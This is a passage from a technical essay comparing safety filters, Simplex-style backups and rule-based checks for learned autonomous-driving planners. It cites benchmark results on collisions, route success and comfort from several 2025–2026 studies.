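The filters prevented every crash when their assumptions were correct, but even the fastest took 28% longer per lap than the network did on the laps it finished alone. The variable filter can't detect a loss of grip. It succeeded because the sharp corners, where grip mattered most, were also unfamiliar. It would use the permissive setting on a slippery road that looks familiar.

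*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a more severe failure, in which a hand-written barrier designed for a simplified vehicle model was unsafe in 29% to 35% of episodes because the simulated car moved differently from that model. With a filter that used learned models of the car, its controller and the barrier, none of 200 test layouts were unsafe, compared with 12 for the planner alone. However, the filter's safety depends on the accuracy of those learned models, and avoiding that kind of dependence is one of the main reasons to use a hand-written rule.

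Control engineers call switching to a simple, verified backup the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for the architecture's guarantee. The check must never pass an unsafe action, the backup must always have a safe action that leads to a state where another safe action is available, and the software must stay within its stated operating limits. Switching too late breaks the second condition.

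The design uses a conventional lidar algorithm to address missed obstacles. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if it is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and algorithm. Engineers can derive a maximum safe speed from this bound. An earlier version could only override the network with a full stop. The new version first sends the violated limits to the network, which can then output another action.

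### Stopping safely and getting moving again

*AutoAgent0* shows what a check can do to a current camera-based planner. The study left the network SparseDriveV2 unchanged and added a rule-based check of each planned path, followed by further components. These are the results on Fail2Drive, averaged over ordinary and altered routes:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
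| Network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, with exact scene data | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check alone prevented most collisions but slightly reduced success, because a car that brakes when its only plan is rejected may never finish the route. In the fourth version, a model that processes images and text picks a manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, and the rule checks it before the car moves. This gets the car past more obstacles but also causes some extra collisions. The recovery decisions take seconds, which is too slow for a sudden emergency.

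Simpler filters did worse on a set of 160 routes. The network alone succeeded on 63.8% of them, compared with 55.6% when a rule braked the car if a safe distance was violated, and 46.3% when a monitor slowed the car if the network was unsure. Both filters slightly raised the driving score, which suggests that they prevented some collisions but left some cars stopped without continuing.

Independent checks are also used commercially. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the learned driver's planned paths. Waymo (2026) calls this layer AI-based, so its use isn't evidence that a hand-written rule would be enough.

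### Why not let the rule drive?

Engineers who trust a rule to overrule the network could let the rule drive instead. The IPG Driver study supports this objection, because IPG Driver itself had no collisions and needed no cages.

A rule can be good at preventing collisions without being able to drive. The safety cages can't follow a lane or hold a steady headway. They only set a minimum level of braking, which makes them easier to verify than a complete driver. This doesn't apply if the backup is the expert that the network was trained to copy.

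Comfort is a weaker reason. The intersection network drove much more smoothly alone than when blended with the rule, but alone it also crashed. Filters can also make the ride rougher. In the NavSafe-∞ scenarios, *AutoAgent0*'s additions raised SparseDriveV2's success from 48.8% to 63.6% but lowered its comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0. Comfort scores can mislead, too. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between Bench2Drive's comfort score and the time a car spends standing still.

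Camera input is another reason to use a network, but the filter still needs positions. *AutoAgent0*'s success rate rose by about seven percentage points when its filter received exact positions. The case for camera input is strongest when the filter needs little information, as with the cages, which use only the distance and speed of one other vehicle and the car's own speed.

Interventions may also be so rare that the network does almost all the driving. The cages intervened only 0.04% of the time, but the recovery system in *AutoAgent0* triggered 20 times per kilometre. Rare intervention shows that the network seldom needs correction, but not that it drives better than the rule would.

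In the most direct test, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (*Mosaic*, 2026) ran the rule-based PDM-Closed and a learned planner, FlowDrive*, separately and together on nuPlan's 1,118 reactive scenarios. A shared check predicts the next two seconds, assuming other road users keep their speed and direction, and rejects any path that would cause a collision. If both planners' paths fail, the car brakes at 8 m/s². Otherwise, it follows the path with the better score for safety, progress and comfort.

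| Planner | Driving score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.37 | 17 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared check | 93.37 | 15 |
| Both, without the check | 92.82 | 40 |
| Both, with the check | 94.18 | 16 |

With the check on, the rule, the network and the combination were about equally safe. Le Large and colleagues examined the last 16 collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Two more were the other road user's fault, and four came from noisy detections or the simple way the system predicted other vehicles' motion. Emergency braking occurred in only 0.12% of time steps.

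The network's contribution was clearer in unusual situations. On 80 difficult scenarios from another benchmark, interPlan, PDM-Closed scored 42.7, FlowDrive* 44.1 and the combination 54.1. The combination can improve on either planner alone only where the two propose different paths. FlowDrive* learned from driving data and often differs from PDM-Closed, but a faithful copy of PDM-Closed would mostly propose the same path and fail in the same situations.

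Engineers can also improve the rule itself. *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that many learned planners still struggle to match the closed-loop reliability of the rule-based PDM-Closed, and partly attributes PDM-Closed's weakness in rare situations to its fixed design. The paper's planner adds dynamic replanning and scores well above PDM-Closed.

These results give little reason to put the copy in control when the rule runs in real time and has the same inputs. There is more reason to use the copy when the expert is too slow for the car, because a filter that checks the network's commands can be much faster than the expert. The car-following barrier needs only a few arithmetic operations per command.
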